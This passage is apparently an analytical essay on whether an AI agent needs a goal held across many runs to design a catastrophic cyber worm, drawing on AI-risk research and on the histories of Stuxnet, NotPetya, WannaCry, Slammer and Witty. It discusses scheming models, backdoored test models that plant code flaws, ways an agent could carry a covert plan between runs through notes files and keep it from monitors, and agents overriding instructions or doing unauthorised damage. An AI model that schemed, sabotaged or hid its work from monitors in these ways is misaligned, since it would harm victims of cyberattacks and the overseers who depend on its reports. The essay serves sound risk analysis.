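# Does designing a catastrophic cyber cascade require sustained, coherent planning?

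## The question and the argument behind it

A cyber cascade is harm that keeps spreading through computer systems after its release, without anyone directing it. The usual example is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from each machine it infects to others within reach. Once the first copy is out, the infected machines spread the worm, and the person who released it doesn't need to do anything more. Release is a single act, perhaps one command, so it takes very little planning.

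Someone has to build a worm before it can be released. Skilled teams worked for months on both Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme, and NotPetya, which crippled companies around the world in 2017, before either spread. The design phase is everything that happens before release: reconnaissance, gaining access, finding flaws, engineering and testing. If release were the only step, an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools instead of only answering questions) could cause a cascade by going wrong for a minute. A long design phase would seem to require planning, since a passing lapse seems unlikely to sustain a project through months of setbacks. The design bottleneck is the claim that this phase is too long and intricate for a short burst of activity.

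The work attackers do in those months depends on the route and the target. They may look for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, or settle for an n-day, a flaw already disclosed or patched but still open on systems whose owners have not updated. In a supply-chain attack, they reach many victims at once by corrupting software that those victims trust and install. To cause physical damage, they usually have to deal with operational technology, the computers and controllers that run equipment such as pumps and turbines, which requires understanding the plant as well as the network.

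### Runs, coherence and goals

A run is one bounded stretch of an agent's work on one task, like a plumber's visit to one house. Within-run coherence means keeping actions directed at one end throughout a single run. A plumber who came to fix a leak and is still working on it after three hours and two trips to the van has it. A cross-context goal is one that an AI system pursues in many separate runs and settings, including those where nobody assigned it. A plumber who secretly plans to start a rival firm and gives every customer a business card, whatever the job, has such a goal.

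Unlike a plumber, who remembers yesterday's houses, a language model usually starts a run with nothing from earlier runs except what its scaffold passes on. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop for acting. A goal can therefore last across an AI system's runs in two ways. Training may have built the goal into the model, so that it is present in every run, or something outside the model, such as a file of notes or a person with a plan, may carry it from one run to the next. Much of the dispute is about whether a goal carried from outside would be enough.

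### The argument in four premises

The full argument is a reconstruction from claims that different writers make for different purposes. It runs as follows:

1. Before a catastrophic cascade can spread, the agent behind it must design it.
2. The design takes months of skilled work.
3. That much work does not fit in one run.
4. An agent that spreads the work over many runs must itself keep a goal across them.

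Conclusion: an AI agent can cause a catastrophic cascade only if it has a cross-context goal.

The argument needs Premise 1 to claim that the agent must do most of the designing. Hardly anyone would dispute the weaker claim that *somebody* must design the cascade, but the conclusion would not follow from it, because an agent could release something that other people had spent months building, or adapt it in an afternoon. One could also deny the premise by supposing that a catastrophic cascade might start by accident, with no design at all. That is possible in principle, though the main views disagree about later premises.

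Premise 2 is about people and rests on the record of human teams, while premise 3 is about agents, which may do far more work in a one-day run than a person does in a day. Compression means doing design work that took people months in a single run of hours or days. Those who think capable agents can do this reject premise 3, but they can still accept all the historical evidence for premise 2. Some may also question premise 2, since n-days and ready-made tools leave less to design.

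Researchers test compression mainly with time horizons and cyber ranges. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For example, a model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, however long the model takes. A cyber range is a simulated network on which researchers test multi-step attacks.

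Premise 3 now needs an argument, whereas in 2025 one could more or less assume it. That year, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 in a pilot report and was moderately confident that the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage strategies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and listed the claim behind this judgement, that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of autonomous action. By April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. That is still well short of months, and both reports deal with an AI tampering with the organisation that uses it, which is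 a different task from building a worm.

Premise 4 rests on the idea that if Monday's run stops with the job a tenth done, something has to make Tuesday's run continue it. People who accept all four premises can draw on Carlsmith, a philosopher who counts patience and follow-through among the conditions for AI power-seeking, and on Barnett and Gillen's *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024). Barnett and Gillen consider AI systems that could automate large scientific projects, where success depends on the outcome and the obstacles are new and varied. They argue that the behavior of a system that overcomes these obstacles will be best explained by its goals. This seems right, but it does not establish premise 4. A system may pursue a goal tenaciously because somebody assigned it that morning, and drop it when the run ends.

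Anthropic distinguishes two forms of misalignment, which roughly means that an AI acts on ends its developers and users did not intend. In coherent misalignment, the AI behaves like a single, broadly consistent agent with the wrong goals. In context-dependent misalignment, it behaves more like a collection of characters, at least one of which is bad and is brought out by particular inputs. These are two ends of a spectrum, and Anthropic suggests the fraction of all possible inputs that trigger misaligned processing as a rough measure of where a model falls on it. A coherently misaligned model might take a small step in one setting to prepare a larger one elsewhere. Anthropic thinks a context-dependent one could do this only if the first misbehaving run gains significant control over what later runs read, or if the same trigger is reliably present in many similar settings.

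These two exceptions to premise 4 come from a source that otherwise supports it. An agent meets the first if it writes a plan into a file that later runs will open. An odd instruction in a shared codebase meets the second if it sets off every agent that reads it. Those who think the agent needs no lasting goal of its own reject premise 4 on such grounds. They can add the simplest case, in which a human holds the goal and gives the agent its next piece of work each morning.

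Anthropic has a reply to the first exception, at least for its own deployments. Instances of the model have to pass a complex plan to each other as text, such as code edits or internal messages, and automated monitors or employees see most of that text. If a large piece of incriminating information reached hundreds of instances over a few days, somebody would probably notice it. This reply is persuasive where such monitoring exists. Anthropic concedes that messages between agents on the open internet would get less scrutiny, and it rated that risk as low for Mythos Preview because few people had access to the model. The reply also doesn't cover a plan that stays within a single run, so the argument depends heavily on premise 3.

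### Why the answer matters for scheming

Scheming means that an AI covertly pursues its own goal while it appears to cooperate. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that searches public sources for real incidents, defines it more briefly as covert misalignment, with examples that include deliberate underperformance and strategic deception. Neither definition sets a minimum duration, so an agent could scheme for twenty minutes inside one run or for as long as it stays in service. If the four premises hold, only an agent that schemes over a long period can build a catastrophic cascade.

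An agent's written reasoning may give some clue to whether its misconduct serves a long-term goal or is only a lapse. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for scheming in AI agents, used a language model to sort the agents' reasoning into categories. In one category, agents explicitly acknowledge a conflict between their long-term goal and the current task. In another, they excuse the deviation by claiming that the user will benefit later. Both kinds of reasoning presuppose a goal beyond the task, whereas a lapse need not involve such reasoning. The misconduct that Anthropic reported in Mythos Preview mostly looks like lapses. When the model met a technical obstacle, it occasionally overrode instructions to get past it, usually openly and in a way consistent with finishing the assigned job. Anthropic's automated monitoring found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder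 to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs.

If the argument holds, the danger comes from models that scheme consistently, which may well be rare, and the important safety question about a new model is whether it is one of them. Developers have a fair chance of answering that. Anthropic points out that a model with coherent bad goals could do more damage but also gives auditors more chances to catch it. A model that misbehaves only on a narrow set of inputs may pass a thorough audit because it behaves well on nearly everything the auditors try. This happened when Anthropic deliberately trained a test model to plant flaws in code only after it had worked in several contexts with the same memory file. The audit missed the problem, but the company's monitoring of the model's actions caught it.

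If the argument fails, brief or narrow lapses could also cause a catastrophe, and they are the failures that are hardest to detect in audits. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's August 2026 risk report, the commentator thezvi goes further and doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than consistent misalignment. He points out that the trigger could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a position in which it has a lot to gain. This is a good objection, because a model with either trigger would behave well in audits and badly when it had its best opportunities. For premise 4, it would be hard to distinguish from a consistent schemer, since the trigger would recur in every situation that mattered.

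How much lapses can add up to depends partly on how random they are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from attempt to attempt, and variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that is variance, from 0 (the model always goes wrong in the same way) to 1 (every error is inconsistent). Suppose an agent attempts a coding task thirty times, and each time its code fails one of the tests. The error is all bias if the same test fails every time, and nearly all variance if a different test fails each time.

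Across exam questions, coding tasks and safety questions, the models' errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer and took more actions. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Anthropic dates the tests to summer 2025 in its summary of the work, so the models are old by now.

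Taken at face value, the result favours premise 4, because random lapses in separate runs differ from one another and will not combine into anything. It is much weaker evidence about premise 3, because the measure compares separate attempts at a task and doesn't show how well directed any single attempt is. An agent could go wrong in a different way in each of thirty runs and still pursue each wrong course consistently to the end. One such run would be enough if compression is possible.

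Events in 2026 have made the lapses harder to dismiss. In August, Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. thezvi objects that the company's threat model still centres on intentional harm. In his view, much of what went wrong at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, was incidental. None of this was a catastrophic cascade, but agents did unauthorised damage, and no one has established that those agents had a lasting goal.

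### Three scales of harm

Writers use "catastrophic" for very different kinds of harm. Costly disruption means lost money and interrupted services, as when firms stop work for days or weeks and then rebuild. Mass casualties means deaths in large numbers, which software could cause by disabling hospitals, water treatment or power. Irrecoverable loss means harm from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control over its own future. In the four premises, a cascade is catastrophic only if it causes mass casualties or irrecoverable loss, so costly disruption does not qualify, however large the financial losses.

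Anthropic defines its priority threat differently, as an action that greatly raises the likelihood of later major harm, for example by increasing the chance of a transformative global catastrophe by half or more. Its August report does not include cyberattacks among the core threats. thezvi finds that odd, though he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. Under such a strict standard, a cascade might count only as a step towards something worse.

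The scale also changes what defenders can rely on. Monitoring that catches misconduct after the event is useful when people can reverse the damage, but the only protection against irrecoverable loss is to stop the act itself. Anthropic therefore limits its argument about the spread of complex plans to attacks that take days or do recoverable damage.

Stuxnet and NotPetya caused neither mass casualties nor irrecoverable loss. They show how long people took to build disruptive attacks, but the four premises concern something worse. To treat the months those teams needed as a minimum, a defender of the argument has to assume that greater harm takes more design. That may be true, but the harm from a cascade also depends heavily on how many machines share a flaw and what people have connected to them, and an attacker does not have to spend time arranging either. Two attacks from the lowest of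 the three scales are not enough to show how design time grows with harm.

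## What it took to build Stuxnet, NotPetya and other worms

According to premise 2, designing a catastrophic cascade takes months of skilled work. Attackers did spend months on some of the best-known worms, but a team can spend that time writing code, spying on its target, rehearsing on copies of the target's equipment, or waiting for a good day to release a finished worm. An AI agent that codes quickly would save time on the code but perhaps very little on the spying, and it would need only a timer to wait. So what the attackers did with the time matters more than how long each project took.

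### Stuxnet

Stuxnet attacked Natanz, the Iranian plant where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to enrich it. Antivirus researchers discovered the worm in mid-2010, and analysts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its makers have never published an account of how they built it, so outsiders have had to estimate the effort involved, mostly from the code.

Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) estimates that a core team of five to ten people developed Stuxnet over six months, which equals two and a half to five years of work for one person. The estimate excludes quality assurance, management, and the people who set up test systems and maintained the server that controlled the worm. It is based on the code, which was very large, had few bugs and drew on expertise in several fields.

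Symantec made this estimate before it knew how old the project was. The oldest sample in its archive dated from June 2009. McCaney (2011), in *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites*, reports that the company traced 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran, which the worm attacked between June 2009 and May 2010. Symantec's researchers later found an older version. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, report that it was circulating as early as November 2007 and in development as early as November 2005. Symantec judged in a short announcement of the find, also titled *Stuxnet 0.5*, that this version had taken a similar level of skill and effort.

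About four and a half years separate the first signs of Stuxnet's development from the attacks of May 2010, so Symantec's six-month figure cannot cover the whole job. If the later version's developers could use lessons from the earlier one, that figure measures only an addition to existing work. The elapsed time can also overstate the effort, since it doesn't show how many people were working in any given month. In OTbase's *The Stuxnet Story*, Ralph Langner, the control-system specialist who identified the worm's target in 2010, estimates that the first version took well over a year.

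Langner also tried to count the specialists. He concluded that one group had worked out how to run foreign code on the plant's Siemens controllers, and that two others had each written an attack on a different part of the plant's machinery. He assumed at least two experienced people in each group, which makes six, not counting anyone who worked on the Windows side. This is partly guesswork, since he assumed a second person in the first group because anyone attempting something so new would want a colleague to challenge the plan. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017), Langner adds that his team first thought the two attacks were simultaneous and later found that one came years after the other. So the six people need not have worked at the same time.

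Most of what these specialists had to know concerned the plant. Operators configure industrial controllers differently at every site, so the attackers first needed the design documents for Natanz. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* suggests that an insider may have stolen them or an early version of the worm may have collected them. Langner (2010) wrote that the attackers needed an extreme amount of intelligence about the plant's layout, a full understanding of how its centrifuges worked, and insider knowledge of the Siemens products. He later argued that nobody could have learned enough about the plant by studying its computers and network traffic. He thought the attackers probably drew on the people who had previously sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme by supplying it with manipulated equipment.

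Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history and politics of technology, points out in her policy brief *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that engineers pass on much of the knowledge needed to run an industrial system without ever writing it down. The attackers could not get this knowledge with computers alone, so they needed human spies, who are expensive and take risks.

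The attackers also had to test the worm, and they could not do that at Natanz. Symantec thought they must have built a copy of the relevant control hardware. Langner believes they also ran a set of working centrifuges filled with real uranium gas. He estimates, in a passage Schneier quotes in *More on Stuxnet*, that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, mostly in the first version, which disguised its damage as ordinary unreliability.

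Langner's estimate rests on his reading of the code, since no budget is public. Some readers of Schneier's blog suggested that the attackers could have used a computer simulation instead of real centrifuges. Others answered that a simulation can't be trusted until someone has measured the real equipment. Even if the rehearsal cost less than Langner thinks, his larger point holds. He says the attackers could have wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at once, which would have been much simpler than wearing them out slowly, as they did. They had good reason to go slowly, because Iran could have replaced the losses from a single sudden attack. In the summer of 2010 it was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock.

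The 2009 version of Stuxnet partly tests Langner's claim about secrecy. He thinks different teams had taken over by then and cared less about discovery. Operators in the centrifuge hall could have heard the machines change speed. By his analysis, the earlier attack on the plant's equipment was about ten times as complex, which fits the idea that disguise had taken a lot of work. However, the new teams put much more work into getting inside, apparently because they had lost the physical access their predecessors had. That extra work may have offset what they saved by caring less about secrecy, which would explain why Symantec found the overall effort similar.

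Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, compared the costs and benefits of Stuxnet for both sides and concluded that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions. Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, describes these figures as retrospective and good only to an order of magnitude. She did the analysis largely to show how uncertain any such estimate is, partly because successful intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost. Symantec's estimate has the same problem, because finished code shows little of what its developers tried and discarded.

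The two estimates are rough, but together they show that programming was a small part of the cost. If each member of the core team Symantec described cost a million dollars a year, which is generous, the team would have cost between $2.5 million and $5 million, less than 3% of a total of $200 million. Doubling that to allow for the earlier version still leaves a small share. Neither Slayton nor Langner thinks that writing a program that spreads was the long, costly part. Slayton thinks the main expense was intelligence, while Langner puts testing first. Langner also estimates that the money achieved more, setting Iran back by two years, while Slayton puts the delay at less than three months.

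Brandon Valeriano, who reviewed Slayton's article, objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier. Slayton replied that analysts also study Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis, because influential events are worth understanding even if they are atypical. That is a fair defense of her article, but it doesn't justify using Stuxnet to support premise 2, which requires a typical case or, better, an unusually quick one.

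### NotPetya

NotPetya began to spread on 27 June 2017, the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp, in a case study for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, attribute it to Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files and demands money for the key. As far as anyone knows, there was no key, so paying would not have recovered the data.

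The NotPetya attackers got in through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program for preparing tax returns. It was one of only two such programs approved for companies that worked with the government, so many firms in the country had it installed. The security company ESET found a backdoor in three of its updates, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June 2017. This supply-chain attack gave the attackers access to any firm that installed one of these updates, so they didn't have to break into each firm separately.

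NotPetya relied on an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, to spread between machines. The US National Security Agency had developed the exploit for its own use, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it on 14 April 2017, 74 days before NotPetya's release. Microsoft had patched the flaw on 14 March, so by June it was an n-day, a known flaw with a patch available. The worm could exploit it only on machines whose owners had not installed the patch in the 105 days since it came out.

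The first tampered update came out on the day of the leak, so Sandworm must already have been inside M.E.Doc's systems, and the whole project took longer than 74 days. The part that depended on the leaked code took at most 74 days, unless the group had obtained the code earlier by some other route. It is hard to say how long the rest took. The attackers kept their access for at least ten weeks, but they could have done that with a few hours' work a month.

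The attackers built much of NotPetya from existing parts. Besides the leaked exploit, they used a free public tool that recovers login details from a computer's memory, and they reused parts of Petya, the earlier ransomware NotPetya is named after. They still had to make the parts work together, and they did that well. They had been attacking Ukrainian companies, railways and parts of the power grid with destructive software since 2015, and a team without that experience might have needed longer to put the same parts together.

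After the last tampered update, the attackers waited five days. In the *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), researchers at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory reconstructed what happened at Maersk, the Danish shipping company. An office in Ukraine downloaded the update on 22 June, and the attack started on 27 June. In their summary, the researchers describe the worm as lying dormant in between, but their detailed account suggests that the update contained the backdoor and that the attackers used it on the 27th to start the worm. Either way, the attackers had little left to do in those five days except choose when to attack.

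Once started, NotPetya spread on its own. It moved through Maersk's networks in seven minutes and disabled the company's computer systems worldwide within about an hour. Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers, and restoring its global applications took 13 days. Its former technology chief later put the loss at $350 million.

Other victims included the drug company Merck, the delivery firm TNT Express and Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp explain that the worm spread only inside local networks and reached firms without M.E.Doc through their private connections to networks that had it. Idaho National Laboratory counts victims in at least 65 countries, although three quarters of the reported infections were in Ukraine. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. Very little of this spread abroad required separate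 planning. The attackers didn't need to study Maersk, for example, because the company had connected its Ukrainian office to the rest of its network.

### WannaCry, Slammer and Witty

WannaCry used the same leaked exploit and came out much sooner, on 12 May 2017, 28 days after the leak. Unlike NotPetya, it was real ransomware and could spread directly across the internet. Hospitals in England had to cancel appointments and turn away patients, though the attackers don't seem to have targeted them. Earlier versions had appeared in small attacks from February, so its authors probably spent the four weeks giving their existing program a new way to spread.

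Slammer is a more extreme example of how little engineering a worm can need. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software and infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet, about 75,000, within roughly ten minutes on 25 January 2003. The program was only 376 bytes long. It carried no code meant to do damage, but its traffic alone took cash machines out of service and disrupted an emergency call centre. Microsoft had released a patch 185 days earlier, on 24 July 2002, and a security researcher had already published code that demonstrated the flaw. People were slow to install the patch, and the author could have started work at any point in those six months, so the interval is little evidence of how long the worm took to write.

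Witty is the fastest of these cases. It appeared in March 2004, about a day after a flaw in one company's security products was publicly disclosed, and it gradually destroyed data on the roughly 12,000 machines it infected. Its author may have had longer than a day to write it, because the finders had told the company about the flaw some ten days earlier, and researchers who later reconstructed the outbreak suspected that the author had inside knowledge. Even then, a human may have completed the whole design phase in less than two weeks.

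Each of these intervals sets an upper limit on how long it took to do the work that depended on a particular flaw or exploit, provided the attackers could not have known about it before the interval began. For example, WannaCry's authors had at most four weeks to add the exploit if they had no earlier access to it. The intervals don't limit work that began earlier, such as Sandworm's entry into M.E.Doc.

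### Where the time went

The table divides the preparation of each attack into four kinds of work. "Documented" means dates, files or the program itself establish the point. "Inferred" means someone reasoned from such evidence to a conclusion that may be wrong.

| Case | Engineering | Learning about the target | Testing | Waiting or concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (versions from 2007 and 2009) | Inferred: five to ten core people for six months on the later version, and similar effort on the earlier one | Documented: the code fits one plant's equipment. Inferred: long and costly espionage | Inferred: copied control hardware, perhaps real centrifuges with uranium gas | Documented: the first version disguised its effects. Inferred: well over half of the cost went into hiding the attack |
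| NotPetya (2017) | Documented: a leaked exploit, a public tool and earlier ransomware. Inferred: at most 74 days on the parts that needed the exploit | Documented: access to M.E.Doc by 14 April. Inferred: little study of most victims | Inferred: some, since the combined parts worked reliably | Documented: five days from the last tampered update to release, and a false ransom note |
| WannaCry (2017) | Documented: release 28 days after the leak. Inferred: most of that time went on adding the exploit to existing ransomware | Inferred: almost none | Inferred: little | Inferred: little or none |
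| Slammer (2003) | Documented: 376 bytes, released 185 days after the patch. Inferred: a small part of that time | Inferred: none | Inferred: little | Inferred: much of the interval may have been idle |
| Witty (2004) | Documented: release about a day after public disclosure. Inferred: perhaps up to two weeks in all | Inferred: some, if the author had inside knowledge | Inferred: some, since it worked at once | Inferred: none beyond keeping the flaw quiet |

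Almost everything about testing is inferred, and so is nearly everything about how the three quick worms' targets were studied. The entries for Stuxnet are fuller mainly because so many people have analyzed it, whereas Slammer's author never came forward. This uneven evidence can exaggerate the difference in preparation between the two. But the difference in scale is real, because any plausible amount of hidden work on Slammer's 376-byte program would be far less than the work needed to reproduce part of a uranium enrichment plant.

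### What an indiscriminate worm can leave out

Much of the effort behind Stuxnet went into precision and secrecy. The attackers wanted to damage one kind of machine in one building, by a small amount, over a long time, without anyone noticing the attack. An attacker who doesn't care which machines fail or whether the victims notice can skip nearly all of that work, as the creators of Slammer and WannaCry evidently did. NotPetya's creators cared somewhat more, since they concentrated on Ukraine and hid their access to M.E.Doc for ten weeks, but they took no comparable trouble to limit the harm.

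Precision also kept Stuxnet from becoming a cascade in the full sense. Langner reports that it infected roughly 100,000 computers around the world, through contractors who carried it from one client to the next. The infection spread without anyone steering it, but it damaged nothing outside Natanz because its designers had made sure that the destructive part would act only on controllers set up exactly like their targets. So the most expensive design work in the table went partly into preventing harm from spreading unsteered, which is what premise 2 is about. Although Stuxnet is good evidence of what it takes to sabotage a particular plant quietly, it is rather poor evidence of what starting a catastrophe would take.

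A defender of premise 2 can answer that an attacker who wanted mass casualties might have to damage physical equipment, which would require espionage and testing again. Slayton's work supports this answer. She argues that breaking into computers is easy and cheap, but achieving a particular physical effect is far more difficult. Such an attack would also be expensive without the disguise, since taking away half of $200 million still leaves $100 million.

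NotPetya complicates this reply. It disrupted cranes and gates at 17 of Maersk's port terminals, as well as ships' communications with ports, although there is no sign that its developers had studied any of that equipment. The equipment stopped working properly because it depended on ordinary computers that NotPetya had disabled. Stopping a machine this way takes much less knowledge than making it destroy itself, so an attacker who only needs machines to stop may be able to skip most of the work that made Stuxnet slow to build. None of the five cases comes close to settling whether enough stoppages at once, in hospitals or water systems for example, could cause deaths on a catastrophic scale.

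Langner expected the slow part to get faster. At the end of 2010 he called Stuxnet's code, which was by then freely available, an excellent blueprint for new weapons, and he later argued that similar attacks on the United States or its allies would not technically require the resources of a state. In *The Stuxnet Story* he admits that the wave of attacks he had feared did not come. Ten years after Stuxnet was discovered, he could name only one confirmed and successful attack on physical infrastructure worth mentioning, the Ukrainian blackout of late 2015. This supports the idea that design is a bottleneck, since a public example did not make such attacks common. The evidence is not decisive, because many people who could have copied Stuxnet may not have wanted to, especially criminals, who earn more from ransomware than from breaking machinery.

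An AI agent under monitoring might also have to hide its preparations, even if it had no interest in hiding the result. The quick worms hardly needed this kind of secrecy, since someone like whoever wrote Slammer could work without anyone watching. Stuxnet's makers spent their money on hiding the attack from its victims, which is a different task. The historical cases therefore give almost no idea of how much time an agent would need to hide its preparations, and it would be a mistake to estimate an agent's total effort by taking Stuxnet's and subtracting everything that went into secrecy.

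The worms that were built quickly relied heavily on other people's work. WannaCry's creators needed at most 28 days to use the leaked exploit because the National Security Agency (NSA) had already found the flaw and written the code, and Slammer's creator started from a published demonstration. An agent that found similar material available could save the same time, but that would count against premise 1. An agent starting from nothing would also have to find the flaw and write the exploit. The NSA has never said how long that work took, and that figure would be more useful for assessing premise 2 than the 28 or 74 days.

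## The case that design requires a goal held across many runs

Suppose designing a catastrophic cascade does take an agent months, over a hundred runs or more. Under Premise 4, the agent must then keep a goal of its own from the first run to the last. The case for this comes from two groups of writers answering different questions. Writers on AI risk explain why long, difficult projects need lasting goals, but they don't discuss how anyone builds a worm. Security studies scholars explain why cyber operations are long and difficult, but they write almost entirely about governments and their employees.

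### Patience and follow-through

Carlsmith asks what has to be true of an AI before it will seek power in ways its developers did not intend. Two of his conditions concern time. One is "adequate execution coherence", which means that the AI behaves consistently enough to carry out its chosen plan without dropping it or undermining it by pursuing something else. He notes that people often lack this consistency, as when someone resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't.

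The other condition is an "adequate time horizon". Carlsmith uses "time horizon" to mean how far ahead the AI cares about the consequences of its actions, whereas METR uses it for the length of the tasks a model can complete. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it might not have time to do that and then use them. He expects many of the most problematic kinds of power-seeking to need "a decent amount of patience".

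A half-built worm can't start a cascade, so an agent that cares only about the next hour has no reason to begin building one, and an agent that changes its goal partway through won't finish.

Execution coherence supports premise 4 more than the time-horizon condition does. An agent could care about something a year away during one run and not care about it in the next. Carlsmith also says that the horizon an AI needs depends on how quickly it can gain and use power. An agent that could build the cascade in an afternoon would need only an afternoon's patience. So his time-horizon condition can show that the agent needs months of patience only if the design is slow, which premise 3 has to establish.

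Carlsmith thinks existing agents have a weak form of execution coherence, but finds it harder to say whether their time horizons are long enough. He sees no strong commercial reason to build AI systems that care about the unlimited future, since many of the tasks people want done are short. But some tasks take years, such as helping a company grow over five years, and training may also produce long-range concerns by accident. If premise 4 is true, the goal it requires may be uncommon, but nobody can safely assume so.

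### Why hard projects need a goal at all

Barnett and Gillen give a more detailed reason to expect that an AI that does difficult work will have goals. They consider projects in which most courses of action fail and nobody can list the right steps in advance. Their central example is the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce an atomic bomb. People can do some of the work on such a project in parallel, but many later steps depend on what people learn from earlier ones.

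An AI could face so many different obstacles that storing the outcome it wants and working out a response to each obstacle as it appears takes less computation than preparing every response in advance. Barnett and Gillen add that opponents make advance preparation harder, because they look for the moves an agent has least experience with. Defenders who patch flaws and hunt for intruders are opponents of this kind.

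They also define such a goal formally. Let *a* stand for the agent's early actions, *s* for the state of the world some time later, and *g* for the goal as the AI represents it. The goal is about outcomes if

MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε

where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another, and ε is a small number. Once you know how the world turned out, knowing what the AI did tells you almost nothing more about whether it achieved its goal. An agent with a goal like this would treat a patched flaw as a reason to find another way in. It might treat the end of a run similarly, and leave instructions for its successor before time ran out.

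However, the definition doesn't specify how long the agent holds *g*, so a goal that lasts only one run could satisfy it. Barnett and Gillen also accept that real systems only approximate the definition. They compare this to a walking robot that recovers from a gentle poke but not from being knocked to the ground. For a language model, the end of a run may be more like being knocked to the ground.

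They also expect an AI's goals to shift as it learns, because training shapes its behavior and leaves its goals only loosely specified. Working on an attack for months involves learning a great deal, so by their own argument an AI's goal might change before the attack is ready. The goals of an AI that starts every run from the same trained model would drift less, but only because it doesn't retain what it learned in earlier runs.

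Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions how strong a goal has to be. A system can tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances without taking every good opportunity to do so. She calls such systems pseudo-agents. All real agents, including people, are pseudo-agents, because no physical system could compute the best action every time. A weak pseudo-agent is less consistent than a person. Grace imagines one made of a huge number of if-then reflexes, which might tidy a house reliably but would be unlikely to find strange new ways of tidying it or to keep trying in unfamiliar conditions.

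A weak pseudo-agent would probably get stuck at the first new obstacle in a difficult attack, as Barnett and Gillen would expect. But resuming yesterday's work need not be a new obstacle. A habit of opening the notes file and doing the next item could keep a project going from run to run, with the difficult thinking done within each run. A defender of premise 4 therefore has to show that such a habit could not hold a project together for months.

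### How a long project falls apart

There is good reason to think that designing a cascade is hard without a goal held across many runs, because early choices constrain later ones. When Sandworm chose to enter Ukrainian companies through M.E.Doc, that choice determined which companies it could reach, and the rest of its work had to fit the way M.E.Doc sent out updates. An agent that knows only its current task can't tell which shortcuts would undermine its earlier decisions.

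The target also changes while the attackers work. Vendors take an average of 150 days to patch flaws in the software that supervises industrial equipment, and just over a month to patch moderately severe flaws in web applications (Smeets, 2022, *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*). A six-month project can therefore outlast the flaws it started with. Whoever is in charge then has to find another flaw, route or victim, and can't choose well among them without knowing what the project is for.

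Attackers also have to keep partial work, hide it and return to it. Smeets describes how the British agency GCHQ broke into Belgacom, a Belgian telephone and internet company, in stages between 2010 and 2011, using access from earlier stages to get deeper into its systems. An agent that wanted the outcome only in some runs might delete such access while tidying up, mention it in a report to its user, or let it expire.

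The amount of damage depends on what the agent does on its off days. Suppose a project takes 30 productive runs, and the agent wants the outcome in nine runs out of ten. If it merely ignores the project in the tenth, it will need about 33 runs, which is hardly a delay. If it exposes the project in the tenth, it will probably never finish. When an agent has a probability *q* of exposing its work in each run, its chance of getting through *n* runs is

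(1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 10%, the agent has about a 4% chance of getting through 30 runs. With *q* at 1%, that chance rises to 74%, but the chance of getting through 180 runs, about six months of daily work, is only 16%. The formula assumes the runs are independent, and an agent whose misconduct had a trigger common to all the runs could do much better.

This seems to me the best argument for premise 4, but it supports a slightly different claim. Because the project depends on secrecy, an occasional run in which the agent disclosed it would harm the project much more than an occasional run in which the agent did no work on it. An agent that worked on the project in one run out of ten, and never mentioned it in the other nine, would finish after about 300 runs if the target didn't change in the meantime. Above all, the agent must never reveal the project, and wanting the outcome in every run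 is only one way to ensure that.

### What attackers' organisations supply

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), political scientist Jon Lindsay used Stuxnet to dispute the idea that the internet gives weak attackers an advantage over strong states. He concluded that the "complexity of weaponization" makes attack harder, and defense more feasible, than people generally think.

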